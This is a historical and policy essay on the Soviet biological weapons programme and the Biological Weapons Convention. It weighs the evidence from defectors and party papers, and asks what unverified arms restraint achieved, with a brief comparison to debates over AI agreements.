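# The Soviet Biological Weapons Programme as Evidence on Arms Restraint Without Verification

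## The treaty without inspections and the two lessons drawn from it

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) promise not to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, retain or transfer weapons that use disease-causing organisms or toxins (poisons made by living things). States began signing the treaty on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975 as the first multilateral agreement to outlaw a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. By May 2025 it had 189 parties (Lele 2025, *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*). It does not provide for routine inspections.

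The Soviet Union, which had a biological weapons programme dating from 1928, negotiated the treaty's final wording with the United States. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014), testimony to the US Congress by the co-author of a standard history, reports that the Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, when the text was agreed and the signing ceremony was a few months away. Part of the expanded work went to Biopreparat, a new and nominally civilian organisation. The Soviet government was thus building up weapons it had just helped to ban, although the legal breach began only in 1975, when the treaty took effect.

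Some people conclude from the Soviet programme that unverified promises fail whenever what they forbid is worth having. Others answer that the treaty still kept biological weapons from spreading. People now have the same disagreement about agreements to limit AI. Both arguments depend on what the treaty requires and why it requires so little proof of compliance.

### What the parties promised

Article I bans biological agents and toxins according to their purpose, without listing specific germs. It prohibits them whenever their kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", along with weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use them for hostile ends. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax bacteria to make a vaccine, but it breaks the treaty if it grows the same bacteria to fill bombs.

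A ban based on purpose makes sense because biology is dual use. The same equipment, knowledge and buildings serve peaceful and military ends, so a ban on the substances themselves would have shut down a good deal of medicine. A purpose test also covers agents that nobody had thought of in 1972. The drawback is that an outsider who sees a fermenter, or even a flask of plague bacteria, cannot tell from that alone whether the ban has been violated. He has to work out what it is for, and the owner can always offer an innocent explanation.

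Article II obliges each party to destroy its weapons and agents, or divert them to peaceful purposes, within nine months of the treaty's entry into force. It does not require a party to declare what it had or provide evidence that it destroyed or diverted it.

Two further articles deal with suspected breaches. Under Article V, the parties undertake to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. Under Article VI, a party that believes another is in breach may complain to the United Nations Security Council, and all parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991) pointed out that any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such an investigation. The Soviet Union was one of the five, so it could block an investigation into a complaint against itself.

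In arms control, verification means agreed procedures, such as declarations and inspections, by which parties check each other's compliance. Meselson and colleagues count Articles V and VI as verification provisions, but very limited ones. Beyond them, the treaty left each state to rely on its own intelligence from satellites, intercepts, agents and defectors. A state that gives up a weapon on such terms is practising unverified restraint, which means renouncing a capability, alone or by treaty, without agreed means of checking that others have done the same.

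### From the British proposal to the signing

Before the BWC, the main legal limit on biological weapons was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. Many states reserved the right to retaliate when they joined, so in practice it was a promise not to use these weapons first. Later talks treated the two kinds of weapon together and made little progress.

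Britain proposed to deal with biological and chemical weapons separately. Its disarmament minister, Fred Mulley, argued in July 1968 that the chemical problem looked harder and that international opinion on it was less clear. On 6 August he tabled a working paper calling for a separate ban on biological warfare, and Britain presented a full draft on 10 July 1969. CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), part of a chronology of chemical and biological warfare policy, reprints the text.

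Moscow held out for a joint ban on chemical and biological weapons. Poland's delegate reminded the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, that nine socialist states had put a draft covering both to the UN General Assembly. Meanwhile, President Nixon renounced the American biological programme in November 1969. Sweden suggested extending the British draft to toxins, the United States tabled the change as an amendment, and Britain accepted it in July 1970, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Germ Warfare Britain Accepts U.S. Amendment*.

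The deadlock broke on 30 March 1971, when the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a treaty covering only biological weapons and toxins, the *Communist Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971). *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* records that Nixon approved moving ahead promptly. On 5 August the United States and the Soviet bloc submitted separate but identical drafts. The General Assembly endorsed the resulting treaty on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with one abstention. At about the same time, Brezhnev's Central Committee approved an expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

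The treaty's wording kept changing until late in the process. The August joint draft, in the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971), allowed agents for "prophylactic or other peaceful purposes". The final treaty adds the word "protective". The addition reasonably allows defensive work against biological attack, but it also gives any military laboratory a respectable explanation for handling pathogens.

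### What dropped out of the British draft

Leitenberg holds that the American and Soviet negotiators deleted two key provisions of the British draft, on-site verification and a ban on research. If so, the superpowers weakened what had been a stronger treaty. The drafts support his claim about research but mostly do not support his claim about verification.

| | British draft, July 1969 | Soviet bloc draft, March 1971 | Treaty, April 1972 |
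|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Ban on research aimed at production | No ban | No ban |
| Use in war | Express ban | No express ban | No express ban |
| Complaint about use | UN Secretary-General investigates | Security Council | Security Council |
| Complaint about secret production | Security Council | Security Council | Security Council |
| Routine inspections | None | None | None |
| Help for a victim | If the Security Council finds that an attack took place | None | If the Security Council finds that a violation has endangered the party |

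The British draft banned only research aimed at producing weapons, which is another test of purpose. The final treaty still bans "development", which covers some of the same ground. The British draft never provided for inspectors, so the final treaty did not remove them. George Thomson, a Foreign Office minister, explained the omission to the House in November 1969. He said that inspection would have to be so intrusive that many states would refuse it, and that it would in any case give "no guarantee against clandestine production". His answer appears in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, under the title *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty*. The 1968 working paper had suggested opening suspicious research to international investigation, but the 1969 draft left this out.

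The British did lose the Secretary-General's role. Under their draft, a state that believed itself under biological attack could go straight to him, and all parties had to cooperate with his investigators. In Hansard (1971), Joseph Godber, another Foreign Office minister, named this procedure and the express ban on use as the main differences between the British and final texts. Perhaps Leitenberg has these investigators in mind, since they would presumably have gone to the site. But they would have gone only after a complaint, and on their own authority only after a complaint of use. The Soviet programme would have called for a charge of secret production, which went to the Security Council in every version, so the Soviet veto would have protected Biopreparat even if the British text had been adopted unchanged.

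Western governments accepted the lack of inspections willingly, not as a concession to Moscow. An official in the Disarmament Department of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1969) explained the British view in a letter to Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who was campaigning in Washington against these weapons. He wrote that Britain had never claimed to offer a verification system, thought one impossible, and preferred an unverified ban to no ban. He added that it is far easier to investigate a charge that particular people are doing a particular thing in a particular place than to establish that nobody anywhere is doing anything illegal, a distinction that later arguments often miss. He conceded that even an investigation of a specific charge might fail if it concerned production, because the culprits could destroy the evidence before the investigators arrived.

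According to Meselson and colleagues, the United States did not seek talks on inspection because it expected them to be slow and difficult, and because it had decided by 1970 that giving up the weapons served its interests whatever other countries did. The Soviet Union at that time generally preferred national to international means of checking compliance. Other countries, Sweden foremost among them, wanted stronger verification but did not get it. A later attempt to add a verification protocol to the treaty collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft (Dando and Whitby, 2025).

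### The case that unverified promises fail

Suppose two rivals each agree to give up a weapon and neither can inspect the other's laboratories. If both comply, both are better off. But each would do better still, at least in military terms, by keeping the weapon while the other gives it up, and the more faithfully the other side complies, the more a secret arsenal is worth. A state that intends to cheat loses almost nothing by signing, so an honest party can learn very little from its rival's signature about whether the rival will comply.

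The Soviet record fits this argument about as well as a historical case can. Moscow decided to expand its programme before it signed the treaty, so it did not sign in good faith. The United States destroyed its stockpile in 1971 and 1972 and converted its facilities while the Soviet programme grew. Under the purpose test, Soviet laboratories could claim that their work was permitted, and the veto shielded them from investigation. The programme continued even after it was exposed. By Leitenberg's count, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet leadership to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. According to the argument, a state that will cheat for a weapon of doubtful military use will surely cheat for one that could decide a war, and the side that keeps its word will be left vulnerable and may not know it.

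The United States had given up biological weapons but kept its nuclear weapons, which limited its exposure to cheating. The British official doubted that the superpowers would ever use biological weapons on each other, since they had "far more effective ways of committing suicide". The argument has much more force for an honest party without a strong substitute than it had for Washington in 1972.

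### The case that the ban worked anyway

The British never expected the treaty to do its main work in Moscow. The same letter from the Foreign and Commonwealth Office is frank about the target: states without nuclear weapons, which might take an interest in biological ones as the "poor man's bomb" if the new Non-Proliferation Treaty closed the nuclear route. Those states would not sign unless the superpowers did. On this view the Soviet signature was the price of everyone else's, and it bought something even though it was false. (A hidden violation also does less damage to such a bargain than an open one, because other governments cannot cite what they do not know.)

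Meselson had reached a similar conclusion from the American side. In the Statecraft interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls visiting Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons centre, in 1963 and learning that anthrax was attractive because it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. He thought this was the best possible reason to get rid of it. A rich nuclear power wants strategic weapons to stay expensive, so it loses if it shows the world a cheap one. It gains from a ban that holds back many poorer states, even while its chief rival cheats.

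The usual explanation for how a treaty could restrain states without inspectors is a norm, a shared expectation that a kind of conduct is forbidden, which can influence states even where no one enforces it. Meselson offers a more concrete explanation, which he credits to a former Soviet negotiator of the chemical weapons treaty. Governments decide on weapons programmes in committee. Somebody proposes one, and somebody notes that there is no effective verification. Then the man from the foreign ministry asks what happens if the other side finds out while the head of state is negotiating with them. He may lose the argument, but without a treaty his objection would be much weaker.

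But the Soviet Union had such committees too, and the objection failed there. The mechanism must work on some governments and not on others, probably best on those that care a lot about their reputation and little about the weapon. The number of parties to the treaty does not show how many governments fit that description, because the Soviet Union was a party.

### Three claims that need different evidence

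Arguments about this history tend to conflate three claims: that the Soviet Union cheated, that it cheated because the treaty lacked verification, and that the treaty did no good.

Witnesses and documents leave little room to dispute that the Soviet Union cheated. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992, under American pressure, that the offensive programme had existed. Its size and the date it ended are harder to establish.

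Blaming the cheating on the lack of verification assumes that a treaty with inspections would have led to a different outcome. If Washington and London had insisted on inspections in 1971, Moscow might have refused, leaving the Soviet programme in place and no treaty. It might have signed and hidden the work successfully, as Thomson's answer implies it could have. It might have signed and given the programme up, or signed and cheated until inspectors exposed it years before the defectors did. The lack of inspections is to blame only in the last two cases. The dates do not show which outcome would have followed. The programme began four decades before the treaty, so a gap in the treaty cannot explain why it existed. But its expansion came after the negotiators had settled on a text without inspections, and Soviet officials may well have counted on that. The Central Committee papers that Leitenberg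 cites date from 1986 to 1992, too late to record what those officials were thinking in 1971.

Whether the treaty did any good depends mostly on its effect on other countries, which the Soviet case alone cannot show. Moscow could have cheated because nobody could check, and the ban could still have kept other states from seeking biological weapons. Testing the second claim would require knowing which governments sought these weapons before 1972, which sought them afterwards, and what else changed in between. Meselson, who did as much as anyone to bring about the American renunciation, was asked whether more states would have armed themselves without the convention. He called it "a very difficult question to answer", because the decision to seek such weapons begins in somebody's mind.

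## What witnesses and documents establish about the Soviet programme

Boris Yeltsin's admission in 1992 confirmed that the Soviet programme had existed, but Russia has never given a full account of it. Ken Alibek, who was first deputy director of Biopreparat before he defected, told Congress that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had called Russia's 1992 declaration "incomplete and misleading in certain areas" (Alibek 1998, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*). Under Vladimir Putin the government withdrew the admission, and according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, it has since maintained that the work was purely defensive. Outsiders have therefore had to piece together the programme's history from the accounts of people who worked in it, a small collection of Communist Party papers and visits to some of the buildings.

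### Four components and a cover story

After 1972 the programme consisted mainly of Biopreparat and the facilities of the defence, agriculture and health ministries. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities among them. The army was in charge through the 15th Directorate, a small office of the General Staff that ran the military side. Biopreparat also reported to the directorate, although on paper it belonged to the medical and microbiological industry. According to University of Maryland slides on the programme (2013), the Military Industrial Commission, which supervised all Soviet weapons projects, followed the work from the construction of a laboratory to the finished weapon.

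*Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson 2025) describes how Soviet agencies divided the work. The 15th Directorate paid for Biopreparat, supplied most of its staff and coordinated its research with that of the army's institutes. The Agriculture Ministry worked on diseases of crops and livestock. Institutes under the Health Ministry looked for germs that might serve as weapons, and five institutes of the Academy of Sciences contributed research. The KGB guarded the sites and spied on the people in them.

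The Defence Ministry also ran the test site, on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. Zilinskas writes that from the 1950s this was the only place in the Soviet Union for realistic open-air tests, and that its isolation kept the germs away from other people and the work secret. The army tested the agents of anthrax, plague, smallpox, Q fever and several other diseases there on animals, including monkeys.

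Leitenberg regards mobilisation capacity as a key element of the programme. This meant keeping plants ready to make weapons agents on order before a war, instead of holding large stocks. He counts at least seven or eight such plants. Jonathan Tucker, in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999), names six: Omutninsk, Pokrov, Berdsk, Penza, Kurgan and, in Kazakhstan, Stepnogorsk. Alibek says such plants did other work in peacetime.

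Biopreparat's cover was stronger for being partly true. The Soviet Union had a large civilian industry that used microbes to make drugs, dietary supplements and protein, and many Biopreparat plants sold veterinary and pharmaceutical products at home and abroad. According to Alibek, officials built on this cover in the late 1980s, when he oversaw a plan to move the country's official smallpox repository to Vektor, a Siberian institute that was already studying smallpox as a weapon. The repository, one of only two that the World Health Organization allowed, had been at a Moscow institute that had no part in weapons research. The move gave Vektor an innocent reason to hold the virus.

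The cover story also deceived some insiders. Smithson describes four levels of secrecy. At the second, superiors told scientists that their research was only for defence against an aggressive American programme. At the third, scientists learned that the work was offensive. Few people ever knew the full scope of the work even in their own institute. A Biopreparat scientist could therefore give a false account of the purpose of his work while believing it to be true.

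The total of 40 to 50 facilities is uncertain. Smithson also gives that total, but her counts for individual organisations add up to more than seventy: just under 40 facilities for Biopreparat, about a dozen military institutes, about a dozen under the Health Ministry, six under Agriculture and five in the Academy. The lower total presumably leaves out institutes that did only a little weapons work.

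### What the witnesses were in a position to know

Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in late October 1989 (Zilinskas says March, against the other accounts), had directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes. Alibek, who defected in 1992, had run one of the largest production plants before he rose to first deputy director. Both are strong witnesses on the organisation they helped manage, but weaker on the decisions taken above them. Zilinskas warns that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance for high-level decisions and picked up much of what they knew about the army's plans from military colleagues, sometimes in relaxed moments. Pasechnik described a memorandum urging the Central Committee to expand the programme, but he had not read it himself and was relying on what friends in the Academy had told him.

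Much of the literature relies on Alibek. Smithson counts him among the few people who could see information about the entire programme, which is hard to reconcile with Zilinskas's warning, at least on questions of strategy. When he testified, he was working for Battelle, an American research organisation, and was speaking to politicians about the Russian threat, so he had no reason to understate it. But he is careful to present the claim that the Soviets used tularemia against German troops in 1942 as his own interpretation of an outbreak, and he concedes that he cannot be certain what the Russian research that worried him in 1998 was for.

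Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist who published a memoir in 1995, is a valuable witness because much of what he tells is embarrassing. He claims that the programme was so unproductive in the late 1960s that the military command considered closing it. He says that a colleague stole a strain of tularemia from an army institute because he wanted a doctorate for his work on it, and that senior officials covered up the theft. He also admits that in March 1992, desperate for work, he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow, which he would have left out if he were inventing a heroic past.

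According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen of the programme's former scientists over roughly a decade for their 2012 history. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the book, Carus (2014) points out that most of the people they interviewed from the programme were bench scientists and their managers. Leitenberg and Zilinskas always asked how the army had meant to use the weapons, but the interviewees had never seen the war plans and could offer only educated guesses.

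### What the party papers add

The Central Committee papers of 1986 to 1992 come from much nearer the top of the Soviet government. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published several from the collection of Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member. They are especially valuable because they were not written for foreigners. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict Moscow's statements that it had never had biological weapons. Katayev and another Central Committee staff member complained that a deputy foreign minister had "no right to disclose" information on the subject. Leitenberg adds that from November 1986 the leadership was discussing a proposal to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the programme, which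 is good evidence that there were stockpiles.

These papers require as much caution as the witnesses' testimony. Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, wrote to Mikhail Gorbachev about the programme on 15 May 1990, and Hoffman judges the letter very selective. Soviet officials evidently lied to one another as well as to the world. Leitenberg holds that Politburo documents prove "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of the programme while he was denying it to Western leaders. Hoffman is more cautious about the timing. He concludes from the letter that Gorbachev learned some details that day, but considers his earlier role unclear. Smithson writes that Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar expansion plan in the winter of 1987, but she cites Alibek's memoir for this.

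The collection also comes from one man, who worked mostly on subjects other than biological weapons. The Online Archive of California's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* lists nuclear weapons and arms control among the collection's subjects. The biological papers that Hoffman published deal with what officials should tell foreigners and one another, and contain almost nothing about what the weapons could do.

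One of the better sources on the weapons is a 1998 interview in the newspaper *Izvestiya* with Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, who headed the 15th Directorate until 1992. Alibek attached the interview to his testimony. In it, Yevstigneyev said that professionals laughed at stories that a weapons accident had caused the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979. He also said that a workshop had copied small American biological bombs and that his people had tested the copies on an island in the Aral Sea to learn how to assess an attack. The 2012 history likewise found that a Soviet bomblet closely resembled a declassified American design. Yevstigneyev thus confirmed the copying and testing and disputed only their purpose, on which the treaty's ban depends.

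The largest gap in the evidence concerns the Defence Ministry. Its three main biological institutes and the archives remain closed to outsiders, and Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the offensive programme. According to Carus, the 2012 history therefore has nothing on the laboratories that served the intelligence services or on the Agriculture Ministry's programme, and it gives only code names for some projects because nothing more could be found. The United States also still keeps an unknown number of its intelligence reports on the programme secret.

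### People and tons

Published figures for the staff run from 30,000 to 70,000, mostly because some writers count Biopreparat and others count everybody.

| | Biopreparat | Defence Ministry | Agriculture Ministry | Whole programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibek, 1998 | 32,000 | not given | not given | over 60,000 |
| Issues in Science and Technology, 1999 | 40,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 70,000 |
| Smithson, 2025 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 65,000 |

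The familiar range of 30,000 to 40,000 is therefore for Biopreparat alone, and 65,000 is for the whole programme, including engineers and technicians. Biopreparat's range is probably due to its civilian business. Smithson writes that about 30,000 of its staff took part in the weapons programme, which implies that others did not, and 40,000 seems to be its entire staff. Smithson's figures for the three largest parts of the programme add up to 55,000, so another total in circulation, "over 50,000", may leave out the Academy, the Health Ministry and the smaller participants.

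Alibek is the source for the first two rows and Smithson relies heavily on him, so the agreement between the rows is weaker corroboration than it seems. The totals are also a poor measure of expertise. The Federation of American Scientists gives an estimate in which a workforce of more than 40,000 included 9,000 scientists, of whom only 1,000 to 2,000 were experts on deadly pathogens.

Figures for output are less reliable. Alibek told Congress that all the facilities together could make many hundreds of tons of agents a year, and that the Soviet Union had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons each of smallpox and plague. Smithson reports that the CIA and the Pentagon concluded that he exaggerated what the country made or could make, but she adds that visitors to Stepnogorsk found an astonishing capacity there. Leitenberg is more sceptical than Alibek about the weapons,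 yet he says the mobilisation plants could make thousands of tons. Issues in Science and Technology puts Biopreparat's capacity in 1987 at 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague a week, or about ten tons a year. The larger figures were never tested, because nobody gave the order to start wartime production. Some of the differences must come from counting different things, such as dried or liquid agent, or lines already running and lines that would start up for a war.

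### The disputed missile warhead

According to the 2012 history, the Soviet Union never completed or tested a biological delivery system for the SS-18, a very large intercontinental missile with multiple warheads. Leitenberg found no evidence for any such warhead. Alibek, however, reported that the Soviet Union could have sent smallpox to American cities by missile, which would mean that cheating had given it a second strategic weapon. Smithson repeats as fact his account that planners first assigned smallpox and plague to single-warhead missiles and then, in 1988, to the SS-18, and that one SS-18 could kill half the people in a city of eight million.

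Alibek claims to have worked directly with the general in charge of the 15th Directorate in 1989 to update the list of agents for each kind of target. But an official can assign an agent to a missile without knowing whether anyone has built the warhead, and Biopreparat was not responsible for warheads. His account and the historians' may be compatible. The leadership could have decided in 1988 to put smallpox on the SS-18, and the engineers could have produced nothing by the time the Soviet Union broke up three years later.

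Carus finds it hard to believe that so massive a programme had such limited military capabilities. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could describe only two weapons in any detail, an explosive bomblet and an aircraft sprayer. The United States had developed better bomblets, though it never put them into service, and Carus would expect the Soviets to have adopted something similar. His doubts are a good reason to expect surprises if the archives ever open, but they are not evidence of an intercontinental warhead. Until other evidence appears, that claim depends on one man's account of matters outside his own organisation.

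### What the effort produced

Leitenberg reports that by 1990 the Soviet Union had proof-tested 13 agents and delivery systems for them. Zilinskas lists 15 agents that the programme turned into weapons after 1972, and does not explain the difference. Seven of the 15 are also on his list for the years before 1972: the agents of anthrax, brucellosis, Q fever, tularemia, plague, smallpox and Venezuelan equine encephalitis. Another four attack livestock. His list therefore includes only four new agents for use against people, those of glanders, melioidosis, Legionnaires' disease and Marburg virus disease, after some two decades of work by tens of thousands of staff.

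A list of agent names does not show whether the strains had been improved, and the programme was expanded to improve them by genetic engineering. Western scientists who later visited the laboratories were appalled by the work but impressed by its quality. Very little of it reached the arsenal. According to Leitenberg, the stocks in 1990 still consisted of genetically unmodified strains. Smithson, again drawing largely on Alibek, reports yearly production of about two tons of an altered form of plague, which is hard to reconcile with Leitenberg's account.

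Delivery was the other weakness. The military had air-dropped bomblet munitions and spray systems for medium bombers, but neither could reach any part of the continental United States except Alaska. Work on a cruise missile began only in the programme's last years. Leitenberg concludes that the targets must have been Europe, NATO forces on its periphery, and China. Many of the scientists he and Zilinskas interviewed also named China.

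The cheating therefore added very little to what Soviet nuclear missiles could already do against the United States. CISSM, a University of Maryland research centre, summarises the 2012 history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which puts the cost at billions of rubles and says the programme "added nothing to the country's security".

That verdict is easier to defend for the peace that lasted than for a war. A secret arsenal deters nobody, and Zilinskas counts the loss of deterrence as a disadvantage of concealment. Any benefit would have come from surprise once fighting started. In Europe that benefit might have been considerable. Zilinskas thinks that NATO countries were poorly prepared for biological attack, and the mobilisation plants could have supplied a large-scale attack with some months' notice. NATO members that kept the treaty therefore faced a risk they did not know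 about, even though the Soviet Union never gained from it.

The 1990 arsenal is also a poor guide to what the programme would have produced with more time. Smithson reports that budget cuts essentially halted the work when the Soviet economy collapsed in 1991, before the plants had produced any of the newest agents.

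## Why Moscow expanded its programme while Washington ended its own

In November 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons. About two years later the Soviet leadership decided to spend far more on them. Both governments had large nuclear arsenals, and someone in each capital argued that these made biological weapons unnecessary, but only the American government accepted the argument.

### Washington's reasons

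The programme that Nixon ended had just come to fruition after 25 years of work, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. Its arsenal included the agents of tularemia, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis, and two fungi for destroying rice and wheat. Nixon added toxins to the ban in February 1970 and kept only defensive research.

His decision followed a review by several government departments. Meselson, who had campaigned for it, explained the reasoning to Congress twenty years later, in testimony printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Biological Weapons Act of 1989; Inter-American Convention on International Commercial Arbitration* (1990). The main military use of germs was to kill people over large areas, he said, and the United States could already do that with nuclear weapons. Germs could also be much simpler and cheaper to make, which might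 put mass killing within reach of poorer states and even terrorists, and the American programme was pioneering a technology that others could easily copy. Meselson concluded that the programme threatened American security "with no compensating benefits".

Leitenberg finds that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in the American programme before 1969. The Soviets learned some of this from published work. Theodor Rosebury, who had directed wartime experiments on airborne germs for the US Army, published a long article on the subject in 1947 and a book in 1949. Some Soviet scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg in interviews that these two works were the main reason their government strengthened its programme in the 1950s.

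American officials also doubted that biological weapons were very useful. They called the weapons "unpredictable" in 1969, and in 1986 Douglas Feith of the Pentagon told Congress that they had "lacked military usefulness". There could still be reason to fear that other countries would want them. In their article on verification, which Meselson placed in the House Judiciary Committee record, he and his colleagues wrote that reliable biological weapons would require large resources and still perform uncertainly, while crude but highly dangerous ones were within reach of many nations. A government without hydrogen bombs might accept an unreliable substitute that would be of little use to an air force that had them.

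Meselson was an advocate, and by 1990 he was urging Congress to pass a bill to write the treaty's bans into American law. But his account is easier to check than anything on the Soviet side, because most of the documents behind Nixon's decision are public.

None of Washington's three reasons for ending its programme depended on what Moscow did, so it could accept a treaty without inspections. Even if the Soviet Union cheated, a matching American stock of biological weapons would have added little to nuclear deterrence. By the time the negotiators had a text, Washington had already renounced everything the treaty required it to give up. It could have learned more about Soviet behaviour from inspections, but on this reasoning it would not have rebuilt its own arsenal whatever they found.

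A weakness in this reasoning is that nuclear deterrence depends on knowing whom to retaliate against, and an attacker who spreads a disease may hope that the victims will mistake it for a natural outbreak. Research on defence partly guarded against that danger.

### A decision without a firm date

The military archives are closed, so nobody outside Russia has been able to study any Soviet equivalent of Nixon's review. The Federation of American Scientists notes that even the 2012 history does not settle why Moscow expanded its programme.

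The date of the decision to expand is also uncertain. Zilinskas usually places it between 1969 and 1971, but he also calls it "the 1972 decision". Leitenberg puts it at the end of 1971, before the treaty was signed. A top-secret edict of 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, while the decrees that led to the 15th Directorate date from January and June 1973. The leadership probably made the main commitment before signing the treaty and completed some of the organisation afterwards.

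The programme was not doing well at the time. Domaradskij claims that the military command had considered closing it, which fits two problems that Zilinskas identifies: most senior officers had come to believe that nuclear weapons were far superior to all others, and Soviet biology was backward. Stalin and then Khrushchev supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and doctored his data, and until 1964 the state kept the accepted theory of inheritance out of Soviet biology. In the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology.

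### Ovchinnikov's case for a weapon

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist and an ambitious Party member, wanted to close the gap with the West. He became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and soon afterwards one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov concluded that the quickest way to get money for molecular biology was to promote its military uses. He could tell the leadership that the Pentagon would probably use genetic engineering to make new and deadlier germs.

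The memorandum that Pasechnik heard about from friends dates from 1970 or early 1971. Ovchinnikov reportedly modelled it on a physicist's 1938 proposal to Stalin for a nuclear weapons programme and asked for the same long commitment and generous funding.

He supposedly explained the tactic by saying that nobody at the Central Committee would pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas acknowledges that the quotation may be apocryphal, but the story did not start with the defectors. A different version, about vaccines and a virus, appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1984, five years before Pasechnik defected.

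Better evidence comes from the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who met Ovchinnikov in Moscow in June 1985. Lederberg noted at the time that Ovchinnikov claimed to have won Brezhnev's personal backing for modernising Soviet biology through molecular genetics. Ovchinnikov cited only the benefits for medicine and agriculture. The note supports the claim that Ovchinnikov had influence with Brezhnev, but it does not show what he told Brezhnev about weapons.

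Former weapons scientists agreed almost unanimously that he had done more than anyone to win support for the new programme. Several said that he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted power, and money for the scientists he favoured. A second edict in 1974 fits their view, since it promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. But nearly all these witnesses came from the civilian side of the programme, so they may well have given him too much credit.

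### Smirnov and the General Staff

Ovchinnikov also needed the support of the General Staff, because Brezhnev left military decisions to the Defence Ministry, where the same officers defined the threat and ordered the weapons to meet it. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior planner, recalled that Brezhnev trembled when an exercise required him to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Vitaly Tsygichko, an analyst at an Academy institute, said that the Politburo had almost no control over what the military bought.

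Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor who had run the programme since the early 1950s, was a leading advocate of biological weapons. Domaradskij called him "our apologist for biological warfare". Some of Smirnov's colleagues said that the programme was not solving any problems and that the growing nuclear arsenal made it unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision to end the American programme may have strengthened their case, since Washington had apparently come to the same conclusion. With genetic engineering, Smirnov could admit that the old germs had disappointed but promise that new ones would be better, and warn that the Americans would get them first.

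Zilinskas reconstructs most of this from Smirnov's position and interests, because no record is available of what Smirnov said in these debates. Two articles are supposed to have alarmed him. One, "Ethnic Weapons", was the lead article in the November 1970 issue of a US Army journal and discussed weapons that would harm only certain races. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have had official approval, and Soviet officers may have assumed the same of the American one. In the other, two retired Soviet generals accused the Pentagon of research on genetic weapons, but it appeared in 1977, too late to have influenced the decision.

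The promise that engineered germs would make better weapons was open to challenge. Meselson and his colleagues, including the Soviet biophysicist Mark Mokulsky, later wrote that nobody had proposed a realistic set of properties that would make an engineered germ fundamentally different as a weapon. Few people in Moscow had the chance to raise that objection. Zilinskas thinks it highly likely that only a handful of people on the General Staff knew that the programme existed or that its expansion was under discussion. In Washington, by contrast, several departments took part in the review, and an outside biologist could campaign against the weapons.

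The General Staff had wider reasons to heed Smirnov's warning about genetic engineering. In the early 1970s it believed that the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power, strongly favoured the United States. In interviews between 1990 and 1993, former Soviet planners described a habit of matching any new American technology. Danilevich considered chemical weapons secondary, yet he said the Soviet Union "could not concede" superiority in them and had matched every American type.

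Soviet officials were also worried about China, which had fought their troops on the border in 1969. Danilevich said the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. Scientists who named China as the target said its advantage in numbers would have made both biological and nuclear weapons necessary.

Brezhnev may also have had a political motive. He was improving relations with Washington despite opposition at home, and he reportedly assured the Politburo in 1971 that "massive military programs" would continue. Zilinskas suggests that a new biological programme would have helped him support that assurance.

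Fear of falling behind is a plausible explanation, but there is very little direct evidence for it in this case. The words "biology" and "biological" never appear in the two volumes of interviews with the planners. Zilinskas estimates that about nine-tenths of what they said concerned nuclear weapons and their delivery. He is therefore inferring their attitude to biological weapons from their attitude to missiles and poison gas.

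### The suspicion that the Americans were cheating

Soviet concern about American biological weapons began while the United States still had a programme. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000), a former American intelligence analyst, reported a top-secret decree of 17 August 1967 that reviewed evidence of a large American chemical and biological programme and called for matching Soviet preparations. He could not obtain the text and found only a reference to it in the index of files that were still closed.

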